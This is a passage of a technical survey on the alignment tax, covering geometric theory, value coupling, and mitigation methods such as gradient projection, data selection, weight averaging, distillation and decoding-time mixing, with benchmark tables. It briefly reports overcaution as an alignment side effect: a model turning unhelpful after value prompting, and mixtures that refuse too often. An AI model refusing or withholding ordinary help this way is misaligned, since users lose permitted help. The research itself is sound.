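In Young's theory of the alignment tax, the model represents a text at any one layer as a point in d-dimensional space. An objective is a direction v in this space, and an ability is a direction c, both of length 1. Alignment shifts the representation by a vector δ of length at most B, the budget. The objective then gains v·δ, and the ability changes by c·δ. The budget comes from the KL penalty, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift's length.

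Together, the directions of all the abilities span a subspace C. The tax rate is the squared length of the objective's projection on that subspace:

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

The rest of v is perpendicular to every ability and, by Pythagoras, has length √(1 − τ). Shifting the representation along this part changes no ability, so the gain available without losing ability is B√(1 − τ). If there is one ability and its overlap with the objective, v·c, is 0.5, the tax rate τ is 0.25 and this gain is 0.866B.

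If the ability may change by some amount ΔC, the largest possible gain in the objective is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

where α is the angle between v and c. Young interprets a tax rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but because the rate ignores signs, that is true only if the two directions are opposite (ΔS = −ΔC). If they coincide, ΔS = ΔC and both improve together.

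The same geometry shows how protecting an ability affects two objectives. Suppose that v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, the budget is 1, and the ability must not change. Its overlaps with the objectives are a = c·v₁ and b = c·v₂. The shift must be perpendicular to c, so the first step is to remove the part of each objective that lies along c. This leaves vectors of length √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²), and the angle θ between them satisfies

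cos θ = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here ρ = v₁·v₂, which is 0 for perpendicular objectives. If a and b are equal in size, the best equal compromise lies halfway between the two vectors, and each objective gains √(1 − a²) · cos(θ/2).

| | No ability to protect | Overlaps +0.5 and +0.5 | Overlaps +0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length left of each objective | 1 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| cos θ | 0 | −0.333 | +0.333 |
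| θ | 90° | 109.5° | 70.5° |
| cos(θ/2) | 0.707 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Gain for each objective | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.707 |

If both overlaps are +0.5, the best unconstrained shift changes the ability by 0.5 × 0.707 + 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.707. Preventing this change uses up part of the budget, and each objective gains only 0.5. If the overlaps are +0.5 and −0.5, the two effects on the ability cancel, so the same shift leaves it unchanged and protecting it doesn't reduce either objective's gain. Protecting an ability can therefore worsen the conflict between two objectives or have no effect on their gains, depending on the signs of the overlaps.

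The signs of the overlaps also determine whether the ability needs protecting. Two overlaps of −0.5 give the same gains on the objectives as two of +0.5, but without protection the ability would fall by 0.707 with the negative overlaps and rise by 0.707 with the positive ones. A developer who only wants to avoid a loss of ability could accept the rise and keep the full gain on both objectives.

Young goes further, arguing that preserving an ability whose overlaps have opposite signs "strictly improves" the trade-off between the objectives. Young's example is a reasoning ability that makes a model more helpful but less harmless. Only the angle improves, falling from 90° to 70.5° in the table. The vectors also become shorter, and the gains stay the same. A constraint can never make larger gains possible, because the developer could have chosen the same shift without it.

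### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

The theory predicts that part of the tax will shrink in larger models and part will not:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

The shrinking part, R(d), exists because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap a little. If m′ abilities are unrelated to the objective and have random directions, they add about m′/d to the tax rate. A hundred such abilities would add 0.1 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. But if the number of abilities grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, this part would not shrink.

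The part that remains, τ₀, comes from abilities that inherently overlap with the objective. Young suggests that persuasive and manipulative writing may draw on the same skills, and that advanced chemistry includes knowledge needed to make dangerous compounds. Researchers could tell the two parts apart by measuring the tax rate for each ability in models of several sizes from one family. A rate that keeps falling as models grow would point to crowding, and one that levels off to a lasting overlap.

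Young reports no experiments, and by December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of these predictions. Earlier findings on model size are suggestive at best. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews experiments in which RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. This is consistent with an alignment tax that shrinks as models grow, but most such comparisons cover only two to five sizes, and changes in scores don't measure how much the underlying directions overlap. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined a different side effect, extra refusals of culturally sensitive questions, and found no clear relation to size across 17 aligned models (rank correlation 0.17, p = 0.52).

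Training data may matter too. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared models that had only been pretrained. As the Pythia models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, their common-sense reasoning and truthfulness scores moved in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.99). In the Qwen3 family, the two rose together at every size tested. These results show that qualities can compete before alignment begins, but they don't test Young's theory because the models had no alignment training. The opposition also appeared only in comparisons that included one truthfulness benchmark, TruthfulQA, so it may partly reflect how that test works.

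The theory depends on strong assumptions. Objectives and abilities must correspond to linear directions, and the shift must be small, because a large one could rotate those directions. The theory describes average behaviour rather than behaviour under attack, and its prediction about size assumes that features are packed at random, although real models learn structured representations. Young shows that several earlier results fit the theory, including the uneven loss of different abilities, but does not count them as evidence for it. Any theory that allows a continuous range between full conflict and independence would also fit them.

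### How pushing one value moves others

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured more directly how training a model on one value shifts others. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, such as security, power and hedonism. Their dataset has 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries, and 29,568 actions that each express or suppress a value. A model judges each action on a five-point scale before and after alignment, and the differences show how far each value has shifted. The "tax" is the extent to which values shift together, for better or worse, not a loss of general ability.

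Prompting a model to give less weight to power can also make it less helpful. In a scene at a crowded health fair, one model offered to guide families and watch their children. After receiving a prompt with four examples of decisions that gave little weight to power, it chose to wait quietly and let the families manage by themselves.

To measure this across the whole dataset, Chen and Shen correlated the shifts in each pair of values and combined the correlations into one number, called coupling in the table below. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to give more weight to security or less to one of the other three values. The figures are averages over up to six checkpoints. A negative gain means the target value moved the wrong way.

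| Target value | Supervised fine-tuning: gain | DPO: gain | Supervised fine-tuning: coupling | DPO: coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less hedonism | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Less power | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| More security | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Less stimulation | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |

Chen and Shen write that supervised fine-tuning achieves higher gains with modest increases in coupling, while DPO increases coupling more. The table only partly supports this. Supervised fine-tuning did much better on stimulation, but it failed to reduce the weight on power, which DPO did. Coupling was higher with DPO for power and security and almost the same for the other two values. The hedonism result for supervised fine-tuning also comes from a single checkpoint.

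The coupling is weak. The figures must exclude each value's correlation with itself, since including it would give at least 1. By the published formula, a coupling of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values. Coupling also did not depend much on progress towards the target. When DPO was reducing the weight on power, coupling was already 0.122 at step 40, before the target had moved, and 0.131 at step 240, after a gain of 0.125. Most of the measured coupling may therefore be background variation in the model's judgements rather than an effect of improving the target value.

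## Fine-tuning and weight averaging that limit the loss

A decoding-time method is worth its extra work only if it beats the best available fine-tuning, which is better than plain DPO or a single run of RLHF. Developers can limit the loss of general ability by restricting the direction of each update, choosing training examples that do less damage, or averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's. With several objectives, they can also train a separate model for each and combine them.

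### Restricting the update

The most common restriction is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction can respond to only eight directions in the matrix's input, but nothing limits how strongly it responds. That may be why results vary so much. The adapter that Xie and colleagues trained on rewritten safety examples left reasoning intact, while Yuan's lowered the model's routing score by 30 points.

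Gradient projection restricts the direction of the update according to what it would damage. OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, works as follows:

1. Every few steps, calculate the gradient on a small batch from each of two general datasets, one of helpful answers and one about truthfulness.
2. Turn these gradients into two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, by subtracting from the second gradient the part that lies along the first.
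3. At each training step, calculate the safety gradient g and subtract its parts along both directions: g̃ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂.
4. Update the weights with g̃ instead of g.

A small enough step along g̃ leaves the losses on the general data almost unchanged. Of all steps of the same length that do so, it improves safety the most.

The two-number model from earlier refuses a request with probability σ(w·d + b), and ordinary training moves its weights in the direction (1, 1). The response to safe requests (d = 0) depends only on b, so the direction to protect is (0, 1). Subtracting the part of the update along that direction leaves (1, 0), so training raises only w and reaches the better solution, w = 6 and b = −3. The weights travel 6 units, compared with 4.2 in ordinary training.

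The table gives results for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on safety data. StrongReject measures safety, MMLU measures knowledge, IFEval measures how well the model follows explicit instructions, and SimpleQA tests short factual answers. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Training | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.59 | 71.07 | 67.28 | 1.90 |
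| Ordinary | 99.87 | 69.00 | 43.25 | 0.28 |
| LoRA | 99.93 | 61.21 | 16.82 | 0.07 |
| General data mixed in | 75.73 | 66.71 | 59.15 | 4.05 |
| Weights averaged with another model's | 83.29 | 70.21 | 62.11 | 1.04 |
| OGPSA | 94.48 | 70.00 | 57.67 | 3.28 |

LoRA caused the largest loss in this comparison. OGPSA kept most of the safety gain and recovered 60% of the loss on IFEval. Weight averaging recovered more of that loss but kept less of the safety gain. On Qwen2.5 7B, OGPSA scored 97.14 on StrongReject, and IFEval fell only slightly, from 64.33 to 63.96. However, MMLU fell from 73.50 to 70.64, slightly more than with ordinary training.

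The headline figure for OGPSA on Llama, an average gain of 32.98% compared with 19.74% for ordinary training, is less informative because it averages relative changes over ten benchmarks. Benchmarks with low starting scores therefore dominate the average. For example, SimpleQA rose from 1.90 to 3.28, which is about one more correct answer per seventy questions but counts as a 73% gain.

OGPSA mainly protects what its general datasets cover. With DPO on the Qwen model, the SimpleQA score was 1.94 using only the helpfulness dataset and 3.17 using only the truthfulness dataset, which is close to the original 3.33. The directions it protects also go out of date, and the SimpleQA score fell to 1.50 when they were not recalculated. Recalculating them lengthened one supervised fine-tuning run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, which was still shorter than the 4 hours 5 minutes needed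 when mixing in general data.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) introduces NSPO, a method that protects the outputs of individual layers instead. A weight matrix W turns an input vector k into an output Wk. Before training, NSPO runs 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and collects the inputs to each matrix as the columns of a matrix K. Any change Δ to the weights that satisfies ΔK = 0 leaves the outputs for those examples unchanged.

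To find such changes, NSPO computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ and keeps those with eigenvalues below 0.0005. General text has almost no component along these directions. The matrix Û has these eigenvectors as its columns, and multiplying every safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ confines the update to their span. In the two-number model, the input is (d, 1) and a safe request is (0, 1). A safe request has no component along (1, 0), so NSPO also raises w alone.

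The model is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a classifier that recognises unsafe answers. Niu and colleagues removed the KL penalty because it pulls the model back towards a less safe reference model. In their experiments on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, training with neither the penalty nor the projection made the model safe but reduced its general ability, whereas with the penalty alone it kept its general ability but its safety improved much less. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and AlpacaEval rates answers to ordinary requests.

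| Training | HarmBench (lower is better) | SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.50 | 34.15 | 63.79 | 75.44 | 96.15 |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.67 | 14.83 | 57.78 | 62.55 | 93.60 |
| BFPO, with general data | 4.16 | 29.73 | 63.98 | 78.32 | 97.20 |
| NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 63.64 | 76.42 | 93.23 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, NSPO lowered the HarmBench figure from 13.83 to 0.50, and none of seven general scores fell by more than 0.04 points. The projection also added little training time. On Llama, a training step took 85 seconds, against 81 with no protection and 108 with the KL penalty.

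These are among the best results for any fine-tuning method, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled examples. Enlarging the sample from 500 to 2,000 protected general ability better but left less room for safety training, and safety declined. The seven safety benchmarks also measure only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused too many harmless ones could still score well.

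### Choosing the training data

Developers can also leave out the preference pairs that do the most damage. BALIGN, the August 2026 method in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, gives each pair a risk score based partly on how strongly the reference model already favours one answer:

Δp = (1/|y_w|) log π_ref(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) log π_ref(y_l|x)

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The risk score rises when Δp is large in either direction. If Δp is large and positive, the model already favours y_w, and further training changes the weights without teaching it much. If Δp is large and negative, reversing the model's preference takes a large change to the weights. The score also rises when the answers differ greatly in length, because the DPO margin then reflects length more than quality, and when the pair shares more vocabulary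 with general benchmark data.

To test each feature, the researchers sorted the pairs by risk into five equal groups and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each group. When they sorted by Δp, training on the safest fifth lowered general ability by 0.08 points, and training on the riskiest lowered it by 3.48. When they sorted by length difference, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19 points. Vocabulary overlap had no clear effect on general ability, although the theory behind it predicts that similar text causes interference. More overlap did reduce the alignment gain, from 3.80 points in the group with the least overlap to 1.67 in the group with the most.

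BALIGN then trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 2,200 for helpfulness and 2,100 for harmlessness. In the table, general ability is the average score on five benchmarks. Alignment is the percentage of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Both models were already instruction-tuned.

| Objective and model | General: before | all pairs | random 5% | BALIGN 5% | Alignment: before | all pairs | random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
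|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 | 76.00 | 61.64 | 65.40 | 64.80 | 66.25 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen2.5 7B | 81.52 | 79.21 | 80.39 | 81.14 | 62.84 | 66.17 | 64.76 | 66.23 |
| Harmlessness, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.86 | 71.44 | 75.78 | 75.93 | 45.25 | 53.92 | 52.25 | 56.07 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen2.5 7B | 81.52 | 80.03 | 80.82 | 81.39 | 44.11 | 52.17 | 47.57 | 52.48 |

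BALIGN matched or beat training on all the pairs in every row, while losing less than a point of general ability. Much of the reduction in this loss comes from training on less data. For harmlessness on Llama, training on a random 5% of the pairs cut the loss from 5.42 points to 1.08, and BALIGN cut it only slightly further, to 0.93. Its main contribution in that case was better alignment. Scoring the pairs also takes little compute, at most one pass of the reference model through the data.

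The alignment measure tests how the model ranks answers it is given, which may not reflect how good its own answers are. Each model was also trained for either helpfulness or harmlessness alone, so the experiment doesn't test how well the selection works when the two conflict.

### Averaging the weights before and after alignment

Weight averaging needs no further training. If θ₀ is the model before alignment and θ the model after it, the average is

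θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

with α between 0 and 1. In the two-number model, α = 0.8 gives w = 2.4 and b = −0.6. The averaged model refuses 86% of dangerous requests and 35% of safe ones, compared with 95% and 50% after full training. Averaging only reaches points on the line between the two models, so it misses the better solution that projection finds.

In real networks, averaging works better than this example suggests. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*) instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model, and then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common sense improved at first and then declined.

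"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" compares early stopping, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA, training the model to match its pre-RLHF outputs, and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. Each method reduced the loss of ability but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat InstructGPT's method of replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

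Lin and colleagues then divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged the two models' weights in one block at a time. Averaging the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and performance on the language tasks. They suggest that these layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, that both kinds of task need. The two models learn partly different features, and combining them is less likely to fail.

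Their improved method, heterogeneous model averaging, therefore gives each block its own ratio, α₁, α₂ and α₃. It fixes the mean of the three at a chosen α and searches for the combination with the highest reward. The search does not measure general ability. Fixing the mean is meant to keep the loss of that ability about the same. Using six or nine blocks made the trade-off slightly worse, probably because the search overfitted to the reward. With α = 0.2 on Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.10% to 9.32%, reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. The gains are small, but neither alignment nor general ability fell on the tests used.

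Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the weights of pretrained models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had made the models badly overconfident. On GPQA, the mean confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no comparable rise in accuracy. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B. λ is the instruction-tuned model's share of the average, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic text.

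| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.35 | 0.024 | 19.41 | 16.31 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.25 | 0.219 | 40.67 | 38.75 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.22 | 0.352 | 55.45 | 48.49 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.43 | 0.430 | 76.16 | 55.06 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.82 | 0.533 | 77.08 | 55.82 | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the averaged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and had less than half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned parent. The averaged Llama 3.1 8B model also beat both parents on GPQA at λ = 0.7, scoring 33.0% against their 31.5% and 29.1%. Rescaling a model's confidence after training can also fix calibration, but it cannot improve accuracy because it cannot change which answer the model ranks first.

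The best setting for one quality can be poor for another. At λ = 0.4, Gemma lost almost half its IFEval score. At λ = 0.9, it kept nearly all of its instruction following and mathematics, but its ToxiGen score fell by 28 points, about two-thirds of the gain from instruction tuning. All nine averaged Qwen models scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, so the results don't quite support Hu and colleagues' claim that no merged model was less safe than the pretrained one. Averaging takes very little compute, but a developer who uses it has to test safety again.

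### Several objectives in one model

Most of these experiments set a single alignment objective against general ability. With several objectives, the standard methods differ mainly in how many models the developer has to train. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) and its DPO counterpart, MODPO, retrain for each new set of preference weights. Rewarded Soups, published in 2023, instead averages the specialised models:

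θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Kθ_K

For three objectives and twenty settings of the preference weights, MORLHF and MODPO each require training twenty models, while Rewarded Soups requires training three. Rewarded Soups can then handle a new setting just by averaging the three models' parameters again, though averaging can provably miss the best policy for that setting.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, need only one. They write the preference weights at the start of each prompt, so that the model learns to read them as an instruction, and vary the weights during training. The training objective has two terms:

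c₁ · (weighted sum of the RLHF objectives) − c₂ · max(0, MSE(average rewards, preference weights) − φ)

MSE is the mean squared error, and φ is a tolerance. The second term penalises the model if its average rewards differ too much from the weights. At each step, the algorithm chooses c₁ and c₂ to improve both terms if it can. It estimates them from quantities that training already computes, so it needs about as much computation as RLHF with one objective. With LoRA, one graphics card is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

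The penalty gives the user more control but can lower quality. With preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its targets for the two average rewards are also 0.8 and 0.2. If the model earns 0.5 on the second objective, the penalty pushes that reward down, even if the first stays the same. The method therefore depends on sensible reward scales and on how c₁ and c₂ balance the two terms.

Research on combining objectives often does not examine general ability. For example, He and colleagues evaluate how well the model follows the preference weights, the quality and diversity of the trade-offs it offers, and how it handles weights not seen in training, but none of these measures tests knowledge or mathematics. Lin and colleagues note that earlier work on averaging models trained for different objectives did not study the alignment tax.

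Niu and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 8B. DPO on helpfulness preferences alone raised the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5% to 57.3% and lowered the GSM8K score from 75.4 to 60.0. An equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences brought harmful answers down to 15.6%, but GSM8K reached only 63.8. SafeRLHF, which maximises reward subject to limits on harm, did worse than the mix on both measures, with 41.3% harmful answers and a GSM8K score of 51.7. Balancing the two objectives did not by itself protect mathematical ability. BFPO, which also balances safety and helpfulness and included general tasks in its training data, raised GSM8K to 78.3 and lowered harmful answers to 4.2%.

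### Distilling several teachers

Developers of large open models have increasingly turned to distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate others (the teachers). Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a version that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash. They first instruction-tune a single model, then use reinforcement learning to make a separate teacher from it for each domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. The student starts from the same instruction-tuned model. It writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that domain computes its own probabilities for every token of the answer. Training then lowers

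E_y∼π [(1/|y|) Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_d(·|x, y_<t))]

where π is the student and π_d the teacher for domain d. The student gets a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer. It also learns from its own answers, which should limit forgetting, as the comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning suggest.

Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining three domains in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column gives the share of the teachers' gains that each method kept, averaged over the domains.

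| Method | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Instructions (IFBench) | Software (SWE-bench Verified) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.48 | 42.69 | 35.80 | 0 |
| Separate teachers | 63.65 | 78.40 | 51.20 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 63.75 | 75.00 | 48.80 | 0.882 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 61.88 | 77.11 | 47.80 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers | 63.44 | 80.95 | 45.80 | 0.824 |
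| Average of the teachers' weights | 59.58 | 53.74 | 39.60 | 0.328 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.96 | 78.23 | 48.80 | 0.857 |
| Distillation from the teachers | 65.31 | 77.89 | 50.40 | 0.937 |

Plain averaging did badly, perhaps because it keeps only a third of each teacher's change to the weights. Task arithmetic, which adds the changes together using a scale the developer chooses, did nearly as well as joint reinforcement learning. Distillation did best overall by a modest margin, but joint training beat it on the 2025 version of the mathematics test. In MiMo-V2-Flash, the student stayed within 2.2 points of its teachers on all seven benchmarks and beat them on five.

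Other results make the advantage of distillation less certain. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on the teachers' answers matched distillation on the student's own answers, and weight merging recovered most of the gains. Its own merge of models that handle images as well as text closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that distillation worked well with a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning but less well with medical and tool-use teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning. Starting the student from a merge of the teachers helped, likely because supervised fine-tuning had moved those teachers further from the student.

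Several technical reports from 2026 describe distilling multiple expert models into one. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses five experts and chose distillation because merging weights or fine-tuning on one domain after another often improves one domain at the expense of another. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven teachers and omits both task rewards and the KL penalty towards a reference model.

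Teacher models can also specialize in alignment objectives. The twelve teachers in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) include specialists in safety, human preference and abstention, as well as mathematics and coding. Only one teacher assesses each answer, so using twelve takes no more computation per answer than using one, although the developers still have to train and store them all. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes using distillation to merge expert models into a model with 501 billion parameters. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but these figures don't show how much the merging itself reduced safety or ability.

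Distillation can also damage abilities that no teacher covers. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for those abilities. Ma and colleagues did not test this risk in their comparison, because every benchmark belonged to a domain with its own teacher.

Sending each prompt to one teacher avoids conflicts between domains but not within a single answer. The question about ibuprofen and warfarin calls for both helpfulness and caution. If it goes to a safety teacher, the student learns that teacher's balance between the two. A clinic that wants fuller answers than the general public gets would need a different teacher and another round of distillation.

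## Mixing the predictions of specialised models

Distillation gives the student one fixed balance between objectives. A clinic that keeps the specialised models can instead combine their predictions at each token and choose a different balance for every answer, without further training. The formula for combining them comes from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, and most other decoding-time methods start from it.

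### The best distribution under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the distribution over answers, π, that maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r is the weighted sum of the rewards. Dividing by β and writing out the KL divergence gives

−Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The expression in round brackets isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one:

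π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is now log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best choice is therefore π = π*. This distribution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

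Among the answers to the question about warfarin, A gives a dose of paracetamol, C leaves the dose to a pharmacist, and E only refers the patient to a doctor. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, these three scored 6.5, 7.5 and 5.5. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the best distribution is 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06 for β = 1, and 0.29, 0.70 and 0.01 for β = 0.5. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

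Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token answers. Decoding-time methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing this sum.

### Using models in place of rewards

Suppose that developers have fine-tuned one specialised model for each objective, all from the same reference model and with the same β, and that each has reached its optimum. The formula then holds for each specialised model π_i with its own reward r_i, and it can be turned round:

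r_i(x, y)/β = log(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + log Z_i(x)

The specialised model thus reveals its own reward, up to a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Substituting these expressions into the formula for the weighted sum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^w₁ · … · (π_K(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^w_K

If the preference weights sum to one, the reference model cancels out, leaving

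π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_K(y|x)^w_K

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the predictions of specialised models one token at a time. At each step, every model reads the prompt and the text so far. MOD raises each model's next-token probabilities to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. This is the same as taking a weighted average of the logits, so the models must share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens.

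Suppose an answer has reached "For your back, try" and only three tokens could come next. The table shows the result of mixing the predictions of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with equal weights, so each probability is raised to the power of 0.5.

| Next token | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | √(product) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paracetamol | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.47 |
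| codeine | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.29 |
| heat | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.24 |

The square roots add up to 0.832, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. MOD picks "paracetamol", which has a reasonable probability under both models, over "codeine", which has a high probability under only one.

A product also lets one model nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. If the harmlessness model gave "codeine" a probability of 0.0001 and moved the rest to "heat", the mixture would give "codeine" just over 1%, even though the helpfulness model gives it 60%. An ordinary average would give it 30%. The effect weakens as the harmlessness model's weight falls, and at a weight of 0.1, "codeine" would have a probability of 37%.

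Vetoes are useful when a safety model rules out a dangerous word. But a specialised model that has lost the ability to produce a drug's name can also veto that name, even if every other model in the mixture can produce it. Vetoes may also make the mixture too cautious. In a comparison in *Swiss-Knife* (2026), MOD scored 0.991 out of 1 for safety but only 0.348 for quality. A model that refuses very often would show the same pattern.

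Choosing one token at a time introduces its own error, because the formula describes whole answers and the best first token depends on what can follow it. Suppose two models both start with "Take" 60% of the time and "Avoid" 40%. After "Take", one model continues with "paracetamol" 90% of the time and "care" 10%, while the other has these probabilities reversed. After "Avoid", both always continue with "ibuprofen". MOD picks "Take" because both models give it the higher probability as a first token. But the product over whole answers gives "Avoid ibuprofen" a probability of 0.53 and the other two answers 0.24 each, because the models' probabilities differ so much after "Take". Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower performance.

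### The same target as fine-tuning

Ideal RLHF fine-tuning on the weighted sum of the rewards, with the same β and reference model, also produces π*. If fine-tuning and decoding both reached π*, their output distributions would be identical, so they would lose the same amount of general ability. If the reward models give higher scores to short, confident answers to mathematics problems, π* will be worse at mathematics than the reference model, and freezing the weights won't prevent this.

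Any advantage in general ability must therefore come from how closely each route approaches π*. Fine-tuning uses a limited set of prompts, and the model can drift on subjects they leave out. Guiding a frozen model with accurate rewards would avoid this drift, but MOD doesn't, because its specialised models are themselves fine-tuned. When the weights sum to one, the mixture also excludes the reference model, so it can't recover knowledge that all the specialised models have lost, such as facts about pharmacology.

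Mixing can cancel some of the damage from fine-tuning, but not damage that the models share. If fine-tuning lowers the logit of a correct chemical term by 1 in one model and raises it by 1 in the other, averaging the two models' logits restores the original value. If fine-tuning lowers the logit by 1 in both models, perhaps because both were trained on the same kind of conversation, the average is also lower by 1.

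Shi and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from imperfect specialised models. Let p_i be the ideal model for objective i and π_i the actual one. Suppose that their log-probabilities for any answer differ by at most L, and that KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) are at most C. The mixture's KL-penalised reward, divided by β, then falls short of the optimum by at most

2 · e^C · L

If the specialised models are nearly ideal, so is the mixture. But the bound is loose for real text. L applies to whole answers, including ones the models would almost never give. An error of 0.01 at each of 200 tokens can add up to L = 2, and with C = 1 the bound is then 10.9 nats. The bound also applies to the product over whole answers, so it doesn't cover the error from choosing one token at a time.

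Mixing also depends on the KL penalty. Without it, an ideal helpfulness model would always give answer A, and an ideal harmlessness model would always give answer E. Both would give C, the best compromise at equal weights, a probability of zero, so their predictions would contain no information about it. Shi and colleagues prove that without a penalty of a suitable kind, no method that uses only the reference and specialised models can reliably find such compromises. Specialised models trained very hard towards one objective are likely to come close to this situation and mix badly.

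### Dilution

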